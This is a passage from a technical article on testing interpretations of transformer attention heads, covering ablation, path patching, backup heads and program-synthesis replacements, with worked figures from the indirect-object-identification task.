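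| Change one word and predict how the pattern shifts | Rival rules that fit the same texts | A head that has no effect on the output |
| Ablate the head (remove or neutralise its output) | A head that the model never uses | A wrong account of what the head does |
| Replace the pattern with the one the description implies | A description that leaves out something the model needs | A head whose pattern hardly matters |

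The best-known example of going from patterns to interventions is *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "While Mary and John were working at the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper scores the model by its logit difference, here the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". The average over 100,000 such sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

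### Predicting patterns on new texts

The researchers labelled several heads from their behaviour on these sentences, then checked the labels on random tokens. L4H11 and L2H2, which they had labelled previous-token heads, had the two highest previous-token scores in the model, so the label didn't depend on names or grammar.

A description can pass this test and still be wrong about what the head does for the model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One checks that there are as many closing as opening parentheses, and the other checks that they nest properly. The rules give different answers for a string such as "())(", where the counts match but the nesting fails.

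In some models, a head's attention from the final token separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all the others. About 77% of these heads kept this pattern on the new strings, and the models that had them usually applied the nesting rule there. The pattern was therefore a good sign of what the model would do, but when Li and colleagues ablated the heads, they found that some worked against the nesting rule.

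### Changing one word

Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" in the sentence above makes "John" the right answer. If a head attends to the name that occurs only once, its attention should move from "Mary" to "John", but if it attends to whichever name comes first, its attention should stay on "Mary". Since nothing else changes, length, grammar and punctuation can't explain a shift. Luger and colleagues used the same kind of control in their sentences about cities and countries.

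TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses such pairs to intervene on individual heads. It runs GPT-2 small on one sentence, replaces one head's attention pattern with that head's pattern from the other sentence, and measures how far the prediction moves towards the other name. It then does the same with the head's values in a separate test. Replacing the patterns changed the prediction for early heads such as L3H0 and late heads such as L9H9, but for middle heads such as L7H9 and L8H6, the effect came from replacing the values. These middle heads attend to the repeated name in the same place in both sentences, so their attention plots look almost the same even though the heads carry information that decides the answer.

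### From patterns to a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* used path patching to work backwards from the prediction. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes through the model. This shows which later components the head influences.

Three heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) raised the logit difference directly. Their average attention from the last token to "Mary" was 0.59. A head could show this pattern whether it copies the name or suppresses it. To tell which, the researchers multiplied the vectors for many names by each head's OV matrix and checked which tokens the result favoured. The name itself was in the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

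Next they looked for what makes the name movers prefer "Mary" to "John". Patching the name movers' queries pointed to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend from the last token to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Patching these four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". To find out what the four heads pass on, the researchers substituted their outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was roughly

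$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 if the outputs carry the correct position of the repeated name and −1 if they carry the other name's position. $T$ is 1 if they carry the correct name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The model relies more on "avoid the name in that position" than on "avoid John". This difference can't be seen in any plot of these heads.

The position comes from duplicate-token heads and induction heads, which are active at the second "John". The induction heads have their usual pattern, but here the model uses them to signal that a name is repeated rather than to predict the next token, so their label is misleading about their role.

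### What replaces an ablated head

The model kept 87% of its logit difference when the researchers ablated everything outside the 26-head circuit. Such results depend on what replaces the missing outputs. Setting them to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a constant. Instead, they used mean ablation, which replaced each output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information but removes the information about which name is repeated.

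A third option, resample ablation, replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. Rushing and Nanda (2024) compared all three in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Zero-ablating one head in a small model could raise the correct token's score even where the head had been helping. Removing the head's output shrank the residual stream, and the final layer normalization then scaled up what was left.

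### Backup heads

In the TransformerLens demo, L9H9 contributes 2.99 to a logit difference of 3.55. Removing it should leave about 0.57, but the measured difference was 2.92 because other heads made up most of the loss. L10H7, which normally lowers the logit difference, lowered it less (adding about 1.0), and L10H10 raised it more (adding about 0.8). Judged by ablation alone, L9H9 would seem to contribute only 0.63.

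*Interpretability in the Wild* reports that removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight "backup name movers" took over. In the intact model, only four of the eight have attention patterns similar to those of the name movers. The others attend to both names or mainly to the repeated one, so it would have been hard to identify the backups by their attention patterns.

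Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. So they measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ablated one at a time. The method requires already knowing which heads to remove first.

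McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to heads L10H7 and L11H10. These heads suppress words that earlier layers predict, so removing the name movers leaves them less to suppress.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components don't switch on after an ablation at all. They vary the strength $\lambda$ of a component's signal from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measure how much a later component contributes to the answer:

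$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

In the name task, the contributions of seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed straight lines, all with a negative slope $\gamma$. If a head switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay level and then rise. The straight lines suggest that the later head was already counteracting the signal before ablation removed it. The results of Gong and colleagues fit this at least partly, because their backup heads contributed something in the intact model and more with each name mover removed.

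Compensation also occurs outside sentences about two people. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it when whole attention layers are removed, and Rushing and Nanda found it for single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. It was usually partial, and it varied too much from token to token for a fixed correction to work. A large ablation effect is therefore much better evidence that a head matters than a small effect is evidence that it doesn't.

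Even a head with a clear pattern needs to be tested, though. Kadem and Zheng describe a study that ablated each of 48 heads in a translation model. It found that some heads with easily readable patterns were dispensable and some with obscure patterns were critical.

### When ablation flatters an explanation

The name circuit implies a simple rule: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried sentences that break this rule. Inserting "Mary was happy" before John hands anything over, for example, makes both names occur twice. These are the average logit differences:

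| Sentences | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

An attention pattern recorded during an ablation may differ from the head's pattern in normal use. In the full model, L8H6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John". Isolating the circuit means cutting every route outside it, which left the second "John" as the only token that the duplicate-token heads could mark as repeated. The isolated circuit therefore always avoids "John" and does better than the model it is supposed to explain.

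*Interpretability in the Wild* had already used similar sentences to test the rule. When "Mary" was repeated, the full model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another "John" instead gave a figure of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. The rule correctly predicted that the model would do worse, but it doesn't explain why the model still preferred the right name 77% of the time. The researchers also found that removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model differently, with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

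### Replacing the pattern

The strictest test is to compute an attention pattern from the description alone and substitute it for the head's own, leaving the values unchanged. The experiment with idealised induction patterns described earlier worked this way. A related method, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other texts that the description treats as equivalent. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a simple account of these heads in a two-layer model explained 35% of the loss, and a slightly more general one explained 89%.

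Such results need a baseline, because a model may do well even when its patterns don't depend on the text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced every pattern in several pretrained models with its average over many texts. Performance on six tasks fell by only 8% on average, with larger drops in better models. Replacing half of the patterns reduced performance little or not at all.

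### Programs in place of heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas automated the replacement test in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026). They gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of a head's attention on short, simple stories and asked it for a Python program that predicts the attention pattern from the text. The language model revised each program once after seeing that program's best and worst predictions. It cost about $150 to produce 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama-3B.

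They score a program by how much its pattern $\hat{A}$ overlaps with the real pattern $A$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Take an invented previous-token head on three tokens, and a program that always attends to the previous token:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ .9 & .1 & 0 \\ .1 & .8 & .1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

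The smaller entries sum to 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7 and the larger ones to 1 + 1.1 + 1.2 = 3.3, so the overlap is 2.7 / 3.3 = 0.82. A program that always attends to the first token would still score 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.50, because the two rules differ only in the last row. Longer texts reduce this problem.

Because every row sums to 1, an overlap of $o$ means the two patterns share $2o/(1+o)$ of their attention. The last column below uses this formula.

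| Model | Heads | Mean overlap, best program | Attention shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 82% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 74% | 85% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | 88% |

The paper's appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%), so the exact figures are uncertain. Most of BERT's heads matched poorly.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the three causal models with the programs, starting with the best-matched heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, on the same kind of stories the programs were written from. As a control, they used programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity then rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced.

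### How much the replacements prove

The contrast between 16% and 1,000% is less impressive than it looks. Hayes and colleagues believe that the first heads they replaced are largely attention sinks, which normally add very little to the residual stream. Giving such a head the wrong pattern makes it add a strong blend of irrelevant values, which can do more harm than removing the head. The categories also overlapped more than the researchers intended.

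Deleting the heads is a better comparison. In TinyLlama, deletion raised perplexity no more than the programs did until about a quarter of the heads were deleted. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs raised perplexity less than deletion at every level tested. Some of that advantage may come from sink heads, which add a nearly constant vector. A first-token program would mostly preserve that vector, while deletion would remove it. Replacing each head's pattern with its average, as Hassid and colleagues did, would be a fairer control.

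On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the models lost little accuracy until programs had replaced 30–40% of their heads. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs capture almost everything those heads do. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them, until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Up to those points, the benchmarks can't distinguish a good program from a deleted head. Each score also came from only 200 questions, so chance could easily shift it by three points.

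A program may also explain little about the particular head it was written for. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. Only about one of TinyLlama's 704 heads was matched best by its own program, roughly what choosing among the 704 programs at random would give. TinyLlama's programs had a mean overlap of only 28% with the heads they were written for. Many heads share a few common shapes, so a general program can fit dozens of them without capturing what makes any one of them different.

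The evidence is better for heads that aren't sinks. In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs worked better than deleting them once the replacements went beyond the first quarter of heads, and in general, replacing a head raised perplexity less when its overlap was higher. But the overlap score can hide errors in the rows that matter most. A program that always attends to the first token would score about 69% on any head that gives that token 82% of its attention, yet on the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, it would miss exactly the rows that matter. A harder test would score only the rows where a head attends to something other than the sink.
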